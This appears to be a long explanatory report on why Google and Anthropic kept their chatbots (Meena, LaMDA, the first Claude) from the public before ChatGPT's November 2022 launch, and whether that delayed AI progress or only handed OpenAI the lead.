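# Whether AI labs that held back chatbots before 2023 delayed progress or only gave up the lead

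## What was held back before 2023, and what could have been delayed

OpenAI, an AI company in San Francisco, released its chatbot ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022, according to Wikipedia's *ChatGPT*. It is usually considered the first capable chatbot, meaning a general-purpose conversational system, open to the public, that can answer questions and write usable text on most subjects. Google had already built two working chatbots, Meena and LaMDA, by 2021, and Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, trained the first version of its chatbot Claude in the spring of 2022. Neither company had opened its chatbots to the general public before ChatGPT's release. This report uses "holdback" for such a decision to keep a working AI system from the public, whatever the motive.

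Whether those holdbacks delayed progress matters to anyone who thinks AI development is moving too fast. If they delayed capable chatbots and the boom that followed, one cautious company can give the world some more time. If they only let OpenAI go first, Google and Anthropic gave up the lead and their caution achieved little.

### From language model to chatbot

A large language model is a computer program that estimates how likely each possible next word in a passage is. The system picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats the process. Hsiao and Collins (2023), in *Try Bard and share your feedback*, the post announcing that users could try Google's chatbot Bard, call such a model a "prediction engine". They add that always picking the most likely word would produce uncreative replies, so Google lets the system sometimes pick a less likely one.

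The predictions come from training. Engineers run a very large body of text through the model and adjust its parameters, the numbers inside it, until it guesses the next word or word fragment well. Google trained the largest version of LaMDA, which has 137 billion parameters, on 1.56 trillion words from conversations and web pages, using 1,024 specialised chips for almost 58 days (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022, *LaMDA*). Google's announcement of the system, also titled *LaMDA*, traces the underlying design to the Transformer, which Google researchers invented and made freely available in 2017 and which OpenAI used for GPT-3.

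A model trained only this way continues text, which is not the same as answering a question. Developers turn it into a chatbot by fine-tuning it, which means giving it a second, much smaller round of training on the behaviour they want. For ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) explained at the launch, people first wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and then ranked several machine-written replies to the same message. A separate model learned from those rankings to score replies, and OpenAI adjusted the chatbot to earn higher scores. Fine-tuning uses modest amounts of data. To improve LaMDA's conversation, Thoppilan and colleagues collected 6,400 dialogues and had paid raters label the replies. A company that already had a strong language model was therefore fairly close to having a chatbot.

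*Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) introduced Meena, which could converse on any topic, whereas many older chatbots handled only set tasks. Raters judged whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. The second criterion was necessary because a bot that answers every question with "I don't know" passes as sensible 70% of the time. Meena averaged 79% across the two criteria, 23 points above the other chatbots in the comparison, while people averaged 86%. The score measures whether a conversation holds together, not whether a system can explain a tax rule or draft a letter. With 2.6 billion parameters, about a fiftieth of LaMDA's size, Meena was a working chatbot but probably not a capable one.

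LaMDA is the harder case. Thoppilan and colleagues found that larger models conversed better but improved much less on safety and on "groundedness", the share of replies making claims about the world whose claims authoritative sources support. Fine-tuning improved both, though LaMDA stayed below human level on each. Whether the public would have found the 2021 version useful is guesswork.

### Training, using, publishing and releasing

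Saying that a company "had" a chatbot in 2022 can mean that it had finished training the model, used it internally, published a paper about it, or released it. Anthropic wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that it chose to use the first Claude for safety research and not to deploy it publicly. Google published a paper on LaMDA eight months after announcing the system, which 9to5Google noted was not live in any product at the time of the announcement. Rivals can learn a good deal from such a paper, but it gives the public nothing to use.

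Release is itself a matter of degree. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorts AI systems into six levels of access:

- fully closed, where nobody outside the developer can use the system;
- staged, where the developer releases it in steps;
- hosted, where people use it on the developer's own servers, as with ChatGPT;
- access through a programming interface, which lets outside software query the model;
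- downloadable;
- fully open, with training data and all other components included.

When a system is fully closed, outsiders do not know it exists, so any list of holdbacks includes only the known ones. In Solaiman's timeline, which she does not present as exhaustive, the number of systems that developers built and kept closed rises sharply after 2021. Google and its sister company DeepMind account for more of the closed systems than anyone else. OpenAI more often restricted access without closing it off.

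OpenAI also had an unreleased system in 2022. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 finished training that August, more than three months before ChatGPT came out on an older model. OpenAI released GPT-4 to paying subscribers in March 2023 (Capelouto, *OpenAI releases GPT-4, a new version that ‘surpasses ChatGPT’*, 2023). On the same day, Anthropic invited businesses and others to request access to Claude, which it had tested privately with partner companies for some months (*Introducing Claude*, 2023).

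Two chatbots reached the public shortly before ChatGPT. Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022) describes a chatbot that Meta released as a demonstration for adults in the United States. Character.AI, a startup, let users talk to imitations of celebrities and fictional characters. Its two founders had helped create LaMDA, which Google was still restricting access to while it worked on safeguards, according to *‘Chat’ with Musk, Trump or Xi*, a Washington Post report reprinted in The Spokesman-Review.

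| System | Existed by | Public could use it from | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meena (Google) | January 2020, paper | No public release | Adiwardana and colleagues |
| LaMDA (Google) | May 2021, announcement | 21 March 2023, in a light version, as Bard; US and UK, by sign-up | 9to5Google; Hsiao and Collins |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Early 2022, end of training of the underlying model, GPT-3.5 | 30 November 2022 | OpenAI; Wikipedia |
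| Claude, first version (Anthropic) | Spring 2022, training | 14 March 2023, on request | Anthropic; Anthropic |
| BlenderBot 3 (Meta) | August 2022 | 5 August 2022, US only | Meta AI |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | August 2022, end of training | 14 March 2023, paying subscribers | *GPT-4 Technical Report*; Capelouto |
| Character.AI | September 2022 | September 2022, test version | The Spokesman-Review |

Any developer spends some of the time between the two date columns on fine-tuning and testing, so not all of that time counts as holding back. OpenAI launched ChatGPT most of a year after training GPT-3.5, and started selling access to GPT-4 about seven months after training it.

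Someone with a lower bar for "capable" could also move the arrival date, the day the first capable chatbot reached the public, from November back to August or September. There is a fairly good case against doing so. Meta's head of fundamental AI research, Joelle Pineau, conceded a "clear gap" between systems like BlenderBot 3 and a finished product, and called some of its offensive replies painful to see. Character.AI put a notice above every chat saying that everything its characters said was made up. Still, the two launches suggest that a chatbot opened to the public earlier would not necessarily have had ChatGPT's effect. Meta's chatbot had 175 billion parameters, more than LaMDA had, and no boom followed its release.

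### What a holdback could delay

The most visible thing a holdback could delay is a chatbot's arrival date. It could also delay the rush of investors and competitors that follows a success. About two months after ChatGPT's launch, a New York Times article that Khaleej Times reprinted reported that it had more than 30 million users. By then OpenAI had reached a $10 billion deal with Microsoft, Google had declared a "code red" and was speeding up work on its AI products, and the Chinese company Baidu was preparing a rival chatbot. Finally, a holdback could delay frontier progress, meaning improvement in the most capable AI systems anywhere, released or not. People concerned about the dangers of advanced AI usually care most about this kind of delay, which is also the hardest to see from outside.

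These can come apart. GPT-4 is an example of public access lagging while the rest went ahead. On a broad test of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, the *GPT-4 Technical Report* gives it 86.4%, against 70.0% for GPT-3.5. The frontier had moved by that much in August 2022, when training ended, and the public's seven-month wait did nothing to move it back. Nor did investors wait for GPT-4, since they had ChatGPT to be excited about. (For the same reason the wait did not affect the arrival date. It kept a better chatbot from people who already had a capable one.)

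Suppose OpenAI had held ChatGPT back over the winter of 2022. Character.AI was already open to anyone who registered and had logged hundreds of thousands of interactions in its first three weeks, so capable chatbots would have arrived on the same date, on a generous definition of "capable". GPT-4 would still have existed. But the rush that followed ChatGPT would have been delayed, because Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI and Google's code red would have come later, at least in the form they took.

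If a developer withheld its methods as well as its model, it could delay frontier progress without delaying the public arrival of chatbots. Anthropic generally does not publish research that makes AI systems more capable because it does not want to speed up that progress. If the first Claude had relied on a training technique that rivals lacked, withholding the technique in spring 2022 would not have affected GPT-3.5, which had already finished training early that year. ChatGPT could have appeared on the same day to the same excitement. Later models would have been weaker, or delayed, until someone else found the technique.

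More often the effects occur together. A release attracts money and competitors, which may speed up frontier progress, an effect known as acceleration. Releases also produce data from users. OpenAI said it opened ChatGPT to the public to get user feedback, and Meta collected 70,000 conversations within days of opening BlenderBot 3. A developer that holds back a chatbot doesn't get this data, which may slow its own next model even if it doesn't slow anyone else's.

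### Delay, or a change of leader

One view is that the holdbacks delayed AI progress. Google and Anthropic had working systems before ChatGPT appeared. On this view, if either company had released one, the public would have seen capable chatbots sooner, investment would have arrived sooner, and AI systems would have been more advanced at every later date. By waiting, the two companies gave the world extra time at the expense of their own commercial gains.

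The other answer is that the holdbacks only changed who led. The Transformer was public, as was a detailed paper on LaMDA, and LaMDA's creators had left Google to start their own company. Several developers had what they needed to build a capable chatbot, so one of them was going to release one around then. The holdbacks determined which developer did, and OpenAI gained the users and the investment.

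Both positions appeared in the comments on *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. One reader gave Anthropic credit for not releasing Claude before ChatGPT, since an earlier release would probably have brought it investment and attention. Another doubted that holding Claude back had prevented any racing, because OpenAI might have heard about it anyway. A third thought that Anthropic could have shown restraint and OpenAI could still have felt pushed to release faster.

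The third reader's point applies well beyond Anthropic. Holding back a chatbot can both delay the arrival of a capable one and change which company leads. Suppose one company could release in June and its nearest rival in November, and the first holds back. The public waits five months, and the rival takes the lead. People who give different answers mostly disagree about the length of that gap. A few weeks would make the delay trivial, while several years would make it the main result. Holding back could even make a chatbot arrive sooner. According to the New York Times article, some OpenAI executives wanted to release ChatGPT quickly because they feared that rivals would release chatbots first. In that case, a competitor's known but unreleased system may have brought the arrival date forward.

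### Evidence about something that did not happen

Nobody can observe what would have happened if Google had opened LaMDA to the public in 2021. There is no comparison group, because every developer in the field saw ChatGPT at the same time. A different decision by Google would also have changed other companies' decisions. Facing a public LaMDA, OpenAI might have rushed out its own chatbot or turned to something else. Researchers have only indirect evidence, and each kind bears on a different part of the question.

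Company documents and interviews are the best evidence of whether a system worked, who held it back, and whether rivals knew about it, but they are weaker evidence of motive. On 8 March 2023, for example, Anthropic published its explanation for having held Claude back, six days before it made Claude more widely available.

If LaMDA was good enough on the day Google announced it, holding it back delayed the arrival of capable chatbots by at most 18 months, the time until ChatGPT's release. For Claude, the maximum delay is roughly six to eight months. A simple model of which developer would have released first can narrow these figures, but the result depends on how many other developers one assumes were close behind.

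Follower lag, the time between one developer's system and the first comparable one from another developer, roughly indicates how long the world would have waited without the first, but it can mislead. Bard and Claude both opened within four months of ChatGPT, but LaMDA and Claude already existed when ChatGPT launched, so the interval measures how quickly two companies decided to release a chatbot rather than how quickly they could build one. Developers who started work after November 2022 also knew that a chatbot could attract tens of millions of users, which nobody had known before.

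Measurements of AI capability before and after ChatGPT's release can help show whether it sped up progress, but release dates can mislead. Although OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, during the boom, it had trained the model before the boom began, so ChatGPT cannot have caused it. A change in the trend after 2022 could also have other causes, such as plans that developers had already made. Experts who follow the field closely can consider these causes when they estimate the size of the speed-up, and some of them know about systems that never became public. Their estimates are still judgements, and some of these experts have a stake in the answer.

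What later happened to the lead matters for judging whether the labs that held back gave it up, but hardly for judging whether they delayed progress. Google and Anthropic lost a lot by waiting if OpenAI kept its advantage for years, but they lost less than it seemed in early 2023 if they caught up quickly.

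## Google's record: why Meena and LaMDA stayed inside the company

Google held its chatbots back longer than Anthropic did, and the engineers who built them wanted to release them almost from the start. *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a March 2023 Wall Street Journal report republished by Fox Business, gives the fullest account. It relies partly on unnamed people who knew about the discussions, so the sequence of requests and refusals is better established than the motives.

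### What the engineers asked for

Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at YouTube, began the side project that became the chatbot Meena around 2018. By 2020 his team wanted to release it, at least in the limited way OpenAI had released GPT-2, an earlier language model. OpenAI had given researchers a version of GPT-2 but at first kept it from the public, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive or abusive text. Google's leaders refused. According to Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on Meena until 2020, they said it did not meet the company's AI principles on safety and fairness. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had announced those principles in 2018, around the time of an employee backlash against a military drone contract.

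Google sounded less decided in public. In *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*, Adiwardana and Luong (2020) wrote that they were not offering a demo for now because of safety and bias challenges. They said they might make the trained model available in the coming months to help other researchers, but Google never released it.

Noam Shazeer, who had helped develop the Transformer, then joined the project. The team gave the chatbot more data and computing power and renamed it LaMDA. De Freitas and Shazeer pressed Google to let outside researchers use it. They also tried to get it into Google Assistant, a voice helper with more than 500 million monthly users, and later asked for a public demo. The Assistant team experimented with using LaMDA to answer questions, Fox Business reported, but executives would not approve a demo. The public saw only a presentation in May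 2021, in which Pichai played two prerecorded conversations where LaMDA spoke as the dwarf planet Pluto and as a paper aeroplane.

Google may have come closest to a release a year later. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, said the company considered launching a version of LaMDA at its May 2022 conference. He said Google dropped the idea after his conclusion that LaMDA was sentient began to cause controversy among staff. Lemoine is the only named source for the plan, and Google fired him that year after he published his conversations with the chatbot.

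In August 2022 Google let some outsiders try LaMDA through an app called AI Test Kitchen. Small groups of Android users in the United States got three guided demos, and others could join a waiting list, according to Engadget's *Google is taking reservations to talk to its supposedly-sentient chatbot*. Users could name a place and explore it in imagination, have LaMDA break a goal into smaller tasks, or talk to it about dogs. Google warned that LaMDA might produce "inaccurate or inappropriate content", according to Washington Examiner's *Google to host public tests of AI that engineer alleged was sentient*. Users could not ask LaMDA whatever they liked, so the app was not a capable chatbot in the sense used here.

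### Reputation, safety and the search business

In early December 2022, about a week after ChatGPT came out, employees at a company-wide meeting asked whether Google had missed an opportunity, given that it had had LaMDA for a while. According to a CNBC story reposted by Newsio (2022), Pichai and Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, answered that Google had similar technology but that mistakes would hurt it more, because people have to trust the answers they get from it. Dean spoke of "reputational risk" and said that Google was moving "more conservatively than a small startup". He said that chatbots make things up and might say, for example, that elephants lay the largest eggs. Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots* described the fear that if LaMDA started spreading hateful misinformation, people might trust Google's search results less too.

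Several people with different interests agree that concern for its reputation strongly influenced Google's decision. When Kantrowitz interviewed Nemade in 2023 for *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor*, Nemade this time talked mainly about public relations and about Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in 2016 after users goaded it into supporting Hitler. Google may have formally refused Meena because of its AI principles but worried more about bad publicity. Google co-founder Sergey Brin, who sits on its parent company's board and has returned to work on its AI, said in *Google Origins and AI Futures* (2025) that Google was "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things". He is fairly believable on this point because, although he has some interest in reminding people that Google had the technology first, admitting to fear makes the company look bad. He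 had already called Google "too timid" in 2024, according to Benzinga's *Google Co-Founder Sergey Brin Admits Company Was 'Too Timid'*.

Safety is hard to separate from reputation because the same replies threaten both. Dean listed factual errors, bias and toxicity among his concerns, and any of these could harm users as well as embarrass Google. The best evidence that executives cared about safety for its own sake comes from before ChatGPT, when they did not yet have a missed opportunity to explain away. In November 2022 Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president of research, told the Associated Press that it would not be responsible for Google to let people mass-produce material without any controls at that stage. O'Brien (2023), in *Google's scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle*, dates the interview to four weeks before ChatGPT's release.

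Google's standard for release changed when a rival appeared. *Google SVP Cautions Against Launching AI Products Too Quickly* (Curry, 2022) reported that James Manyika, a senior vice president, was still warning a conference in December 2022 about the technology's "extraordinary range of risks". By February 2023 Google had announced Bard. The company said that it often reassesses the conditions for releasing products, and that because there was so much excitement, it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect. Excitement would not have changed a fixed safety standard. In Google's defence, withholding a similar chatbot prevented much less harm once millions of people were using ChatGPT, so someone who sincerely wanted to prevent harm could have opposed a release in 2021 and supported one in 2023.

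The suspicion that Google was protecting its search business rests on weaker testimony. Google's parent company, Alphabet, took in nearly $283 billion in 2022, most of it from search advertising. A chatbot could cut into that by giving bad answers that cost Google its users' trust, or by giving good answers that left users with no reason to click on an advertisement. Fox Business reported that executives worried about what public demos could do to Google's reputation and its search business, which sounds more like the fear of bad answers. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who went on to work at Google, recalls in ITPro's *‘LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT’* that about half the people there were "brutal skeptics". They said that LaMDA would never be safe, would always make things up and would undermine search. The other half thought that it was the future of search. Suleyman now runs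 AI at Microsoft, which competes with Google in search and backed OpenAI, so a story of Google smothering its own invention suits him. (ITPro has him at Google when ChatGPT launched and also starting a rival company months earlier, so it is unclear how much of 2022 he saw from inside.)

Google was also willing to use the technology in search, at least in small ways. The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT* reported that the company already used some of what it had developed for LaMDA to recognise when people searching might need personal help. Elizabeth Reid, a vice president for search, said Google had run internal demonstrations of search with generated answers since early 2022.

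Google's refusal to give outside researchers access helps to distinguish between these explanations. Giving a few hundred academics a research chatbot would not have noticeably reduced advertising revenue or required a finished product, but the academics could have published its worst replies. Google also withheld its image generators, which posed no obvious threat to search. Fear of embarrassment and concern about misuse each fit both decisions. Protecting search revenue probably made executives less eager to hurry, but there is little sign that it was the deciding factor.

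### How close LaMDA was to a product

Pichai later put more weight on quality. On a podcast in April 2026, he said Google had held back a system that was not good enough, and he denied that it had missed the rise of chatbots, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026). In remarks also covered by The Mainstream's *Sundar Pichai says Google built chatbot tech before ChatGPT but delayed launch*, he said the LaMDA that Lemoine talked to was in effect an early version of a chatbot like ChatGPT. But he said it still gave answers that could be dangerous or inconsistent, and it had not had enough reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method of fine-tuning on people's rankings that OpenAI used for ChatGPT.

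Pichai is defending a decision made under his leadership, and he spoke after Google had largely recovered, when it was easier to describe the delay as a choice. Fortune (2025) reported in December that analysts were raving about Google's latest model while OpenAI had declared a "code red" of its own.

Still, the technical record partly supports him. Thoppilan and colleagues used people's ratings to improve LaMDA, but mostly to sort its output. The model wrote several candidate replies, predicted how people would rate each one, discarded those that scored too low on safety and sent the best of the rest. The researchers also trained it further on conversations that had passed similar filters. OpenAI went further with ChatGPT by using people's ratings to adjust the model directly.

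LaMDA was good at conversation but mediocre at providing information. Raters found that 92.3% of its replies made sense. Known sources supported 73.2% of the replies that made claims about the world. When LaMDA played Mount Everest to teach people about it, raters judged 65% of its replies helpful. When it recommended music, they judged 57% helpful, and about 7% of its replies contained a broken link.

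In one example from the paper, LaMDA was asked about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne and first wrote that she had inspired the painter Miró, whose career was largely over before her first solo exhibitions. A second stage of the system searched for evidence, found none and replaced the claim with one about her practice of Japanese flower arrangement. Thoppilan and colleagues reported success with this method only on simple questions of fact.

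The tests also left a lot unexamined. Meena's fixed test conversations left out deeper factual questions and basic arithmetic, as Adiwardana and colleagues acknowledged. About a third of longer chats with the basic version of Meena became repetitive towards the end, until the team added a rule to remove repeated replies. LaMDA's safety test covered 1,458 replies to provocative conversations. A fault that appears once in 10,000 replies would probably not show up in a test of that size, but a chatbot with a million users would produce it many times a day. Thoppilan and colleagues said that their testers found common problems but missed rare ones. In a January 2022 post about the work, they called their safety measure "very early work", and the paper describes LaMDA as a recipe for future products rather than a final version.

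Neither set of tests could show whether ordinary people would find the chatbot useful. A few professional writers tried a writing assistant built on LaMDA. O'Brien reported that some liked it as a quicker way to look things up, but that it wrote dull sentences full of clichés. The novelist Robin Sloan found it of little use.

But Sloan was no more impressed by ChatGPT as a literary assistant, and its flaws did not deter the public. More than a million people had signed up by the time OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned in December 2022 that it was a mistake to rely on ChatGPT for anything important. So LaMDA could have been good enough to become the first capable chatbot even if Pichai is right that it fell short of Google's standards.

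Bard is the closest thing to a test of this, because it ran on a light version of LaMDA. Google announced it on 6 February 2023, the day before a Microsoft event about adding OpenAI's technology to Bing. Google's preview contained factual errors, and Mollman (2023) reported that employees questioned Pichai about the company's plans after what the article called a "demoralizing" demo. A week after the announcement, John Hennessy and Vint Cerf, both with Google, said chatbots needed a lot more work (SiliconANGLE, 2023). The version Google released to the public in March had limited capabilities (AIwire, 2023), and critics complained of inaccuracies and a rushed launch.

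Google's fears about quality were therefore justified, but the consequences were bearable. Microsoft's preview contained errors too, and the company had to limit the length of chats after its chatbot gave some users disturbing replies. Despite its poor start, Bard became Google's main AI product under the name Gemini.

Google also released Bard to the public less than four months after ChatGPT launched. It could not have moved as fast earlier, because it had kept improving LaMDA in the meantime. But the speed suggests that LaMDA was unready partly because Google had decided not to release it, since a company with no plans to launch a chatbot has little reason to do the dull work of making one fit for the public. Brin admits that Google underinvested in the years after it published the Transformer and did not take the technology seriously enough.

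### The engineers who left

De Freitas and Shazeer grew frustrated and prepared to leave. Pichai personally asked them to stay and keep working on LaMDA but did not promise to release it. They left in late 2021 and incorporated their company, Character.AI, that November. Shazeer later said they had decided they would "probably have more luck launching stuff as a startup".

Their new chatbot was open to the public in September 2022, about ten months after they founded the company and more than two months before ChatGPT. Google kept LaMDA, including its code and trained parameters, but its former employees knew how to build something similar. In a field like this, a company can hold back an idea only until the people who understand it leave, raise money and build it again.

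Suleyman also left, to co-found Inflection AI, which raised about $1.5 billion and built a cluster of 22,000 specialised chips, though its chatbot came out after ChatGPT. Brin credits OpenAI with seeing the opportunity, and adds that some of the people who seized it, such as Ilya Sutskever, had come from Google.

Google's decision to hold back its chatbots helped create this competition, since the engineers left largely because Google would not release their work. Before that, it did cause some delay. De Freitas and Shazeer had been asking for a release since about 2020, but the public could not use a chatbot of theirs until the autumn of 2022. Starting again also set them back, because their new company lacked Google's computing power and the half a billion people who already used Google Assistant.

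### How much of the delay was restraint

Google showed restraint only when it could have offered a usable chatbot and chose not to. Its refusal to release Meena in 2020 was restraint, but it did not delay the arrival of a capable chatbot, since Meena was probably not one.

Restraint probably accounts for roughly six to 14 months of Google's own delay in releasing LaMDA, and the lower half of that range seems more likely. If Lemoine is right that Google seriously considered a launch in May 2022, the company gave up a lead of a little over six months on ChatGPT. If Google had instead begun a Bard-style rush when it announced LaMDA in May 2021, and had finished just as quickly, it would have released a public chatbot around September 2021, some 14 months before ChatGPT. That second estimate is generous, because the 2021 version of LaMDA was weaker than the one behind Bard.

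Whatever Google's motive, people who wanted a chatbot in the summer of 2022 went without one. The motive mattered more for how long the holdback could last. A company that fears embarrassment will wait until having no chatbot is more embarrassing than having a bad one, and Google reached that point within weeks of ChatGPT's release. Kantrowitz reported that Nemade is convinced Google would otherwise have kept holding the technology back, which would mean that a competitor determined when the holdback ended.

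Google held back its chatbots to protect its users and its reputation. Papers put neither at much risk, so it kept publishing its methods, which a company trying to slow down AI would have kept secret. In the same November 2022 interview in which he defended Google's caution about releases, Ghahramani said with some pride that the company was a leader in publishing AI research for others to build on.

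## Anthropic's record: how an unreleased Claude affected the launch of ChatGPT

Anthropic held its chatbot back for less time than Google did. Anthropic says it worried that a good chatbot would set off a race, whereas Google worried mostly that bad replies would harm its users and its reputation. The race started anyway, and several reports suggest that news of the unreleased Claude helped start it by pushing OpenAI to launch ChatGPT months earlier than planned.

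### What Anthropic had, and when

Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's vice president of research, left the company in late 2020 with several colleagues and founded Anthropic, according to a Reuters report that Daily Sabah carried in June 2026. Nobody seems to dispute that Anthropic had a working Claude before ChatGPT came out, but accounts differ on when. Anthropic says it trained the first version in the spring of 2022, while Reuters puts the training early that year. Ben Mann, an Anthropic co-founder, has described a version that the company shared with friends and family in Slack. Across these accounts and TIME's, the dates range from March to late summer.

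People may be dating when Claude was ready from different points, such as the end of the model's main training or the first version that friends could use. A chatbot that friends enjoy in a messaging app still isn't ready for the public. Anthropic gave up a lead of eight months over ChatGPT if the public could have used Claude in March, but three months if Claude was ready only at the end of August. Summer seems more likely for a version fit for the public, because Anthropic was less than two years old and had never run a consumer product.

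The first Claude was probably a better example of a capable chatbot than LaMDA was. In explaining why it had begun to offer Claude, Anthropic said in March 2023 that the gap between Claude and the best publicly available systems had narrowed, which implies that Claude had been clearly ahead of them a year before. This is the company's opinion of its own product, but it is worth taking seriously because Anthropic was among the developers working on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Pichai said LaMDA had not had enough of.

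### Why Anthropic waited

Anthropic first publicly explained why it had held Claude back in a passage about research that makes AI more capable. It wrote that it tried "to be thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities", and that it had chosen to use Claude for safety research. Elsewhere in the document, it warned that rapid progress could trigger races in which companies or nations deploy untrustworthy systems, but it did not say outright that this risk was why it had held Claude back.

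In February 2026, Amodei explained why Anthropic had held Claude back, on a podcast hosted by the Indian entrepreneur Nikhil Kamath. According to NDTV, he said "We were worried that it would kick off an arms race" and added that a race would leave Anthropic too little time to build such systems safely. He called the situation a "one-time overhang", meaning Anthropic briefly had an edge it chose not to use. He also said a couple of other companies could see how powerful the models were. If he thought so in 2022, he can't have expected the wait to last long.

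The way the holdback ended suggests that this reason was not made up afterwards, even though it was given more than three years later. If Anthropic had only wanted more time to study Claude, ChatGPT's launch would have given it little reason to stop waiting. A company worried about showing its rivals something new would have less reason to wait once another company had shown them. Amodei described Anthropic's thinking after ChatGPT in this way, saying that the arms race had begun and so the company could release its model.

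The need for money may also have helped end the wait. By February 2023 Anthropic was in talks to raise $300 million, according to the New York Times article in Khaleej Times, and a company looking for investors has good reason to start selling its product. Anthropic also gave both of its explanations after ChatGPT's success, when it could take pride in having waited.

Amodei said that because of the decision "probably the world gained a few months". He also called it "very commercially expensive" and said that Anthropic had probably ceded the lead in consumer AI. He has an interest in this account, since it presents his company's second place among consumers as a sacrifice. Anthropic may also have given up less than he thinks. Forbes' *The AI Era Begins Right Now* (2023) reported that OpenAI had to move some of ChatGPT's load onto its training supercomputer, which was custom-built with Microsoft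 and Nvidia, and still had to turn users away. Anthropic would have had to find a great deal of computing power in 2022 to serve that many users.

His estimate of a few months fits the dates if ChatGPT would have come out on 30 November 2022 whatever Anthropic did. Reporting on OpenAI's decision casts doubt on that assumption.

### OpenAI's chatbot before November

OpenAI had its own chatbot for most of 2022 but did not think highly of it. The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024) traces the project to December 2021, when OpenAI was working on WebGPT, a tool that searched the internet and wrote answers. The team liked WebGPT's conversational format and built something similar on GPT-3.5.

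Testers were lukewarm. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, recalled that people did not know what they were supposed to talk to the chatbot about (Kahn, 2023, *The inside story of ChatGPT*). OpenAI gave the prototype to about 50 friends and relatives of the team, and one researcher recalled that only about a tenth of them used it every day. Two of them, both company founders, talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day. OpenAI had also shown a chatbot at a Microsoft conference that year, and The Verge reported that it drew almost no interest.

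The company then tried to build expert chatbots for particular professions, but it lacked the right data to train them. That autumn it shelved the general chatbot to focus on the specialised ones, according to a Forbes report that Willison (2025) quoted on his blog.

Meanwhile, OpenAI had placed most of its hopes on GPT-4. The New York Times reported that the company planned to release it in early 2023, along with a few chatbots for people to try it with. Four people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had at one point considered launching a chat-based assistant alongside GPT-4 in March 2023. Brockman later wrote that the team had expected the "real moment of excitement" to come with that launch, according to Business Insider.

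### Two weeks to launch

The plan changed in mid-November. Reuters reported that rumours of Anthropic's chatbot led Altman to demand a chatbot from his staff as quickly as possible. In the report, carried by Daily Sabah, one person recalled that staff suddenly had to "ship this in two weeks". Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* also reports the rumours but says Anthropic had no imminent release planned.

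The New York Times had already reported in February 2023, citing unnamed people with knowledge of OpenAI, that the company's executives feared rivals, though the article did not name Anthropic. The executives also thought that releasing something built on an older model would bring in feedback to improve GPT-4. ChatGPT came out 13 days after staff received the assignment, so the order came on about 17 November. An Atlantic article excerpted in Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT* also reported that Altman pressed ahead to beat a competitor and see how ordinary people would use the system, although some employees were nervous about rushing out an unfinished product.

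Reuters wrote that Altman told staff to develop a chatbot, but they did not build it from scratch in two weeks. Christina Kim, an OpenAI researcher, told The Verge that much of the system already existed and that the untested part was its security. The team cancelled its Thanksgiving plans and spent much of the time looking for ways to make the chatbot misbehave. A rumour could therefore have changed the launch date but not given OpenAI the technology.

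OpenAI staff who spoke on the record explained the launch differently. Heaven (2023) interviewed four of them for *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, and none mentioned a competitor. John Schulman, a co-founder who led the work on the chat interface, said that OpenAI had tested earlier versions for a few months and that testers liked them. The company's limited checks suggested that ChatGPT was somewhat more factual and safer than language models already on the market, so OpenAI released it. "You can't wait until your system is perfect to release it", Schulman said.

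Kim and her colleague Liam Fedus said Schulman had the deciding vote. Some people wanted to wait for GPT-4, or at least for something more polished. Schulman and Altman both wanted to release AI to the public quickly.

Brockman described the release as almost a Hail Mary, a last desperate attempt after the other efforts had failed. In the passage that Willison quoted, Forbes attributed OpenAI's change of mind to these failures and to the excitement over Stable Diffusion, an image generator that another company had released in August. Kahn noted that OpenAI was raising money at the time, but OpenAI told him that the timing was a coincidence.

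### Whether the rumour made the difference

Most of these explanations are compatible. Schulman may have wanted an early launch for months and won the argument when Altman heard about Claude. The staff whom Heaven interviewed did not say that a rumour about a competitor had rushed them, but this is weak evidence that it hadn't. They had little reason to volunteer it when speaking publicly about a hugely successful product, and much of what they discussed was whether ChatGPT had been safe enough to release.

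The anonymous accounts also have weaknesses. Reuters published its report, a story about the feud between Altman and Amodei, while both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Its sources were recalling events more than three years old, and the claim that one man's secret project provoked the other fits a story about a feud. Schulman did not respond to Reuters' request for comment. Reporters at different outlets may also have talked to some of the same people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. The New York Times article is the most useful check because it appeared about two months after the launch, when memories were fresh, and already mentioned the fear of rivals.

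The two-week deadline is the best reason to believe the rumour. OpenAI's wish for feedback, its failed expert chatbots and the success of Stable Diffusion were good reasons to release a chatbot at some point, but they don't explain why staff had to finish one over a holiday, with security testing still to do and a much better model a few months away. Meta had also just given OpenAI a reason to be careful by withdrawing Galactica, a system for scientific writing, after three days because it generated false research. Nick Turley, who runs the ChatGPT product, told The Verge that he would certainly not have launched it just before a holiday week if he had known how big it would be. The belief that a rival was about to launch would explain the hurry far better than anything else in the record.

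It is less certain that the rumour brought the launch forward by the full four months from 30 November to March. March was only a date OpenAI had considered, and Schulman was already pressing for an early release and might have secured one in December or January. GPT-4 might also have come out before March if ChatGPT had not existed, since Forbes reported that long-term work on GPT-4 became a lower priority while OpenAI dealt with the surge of users.

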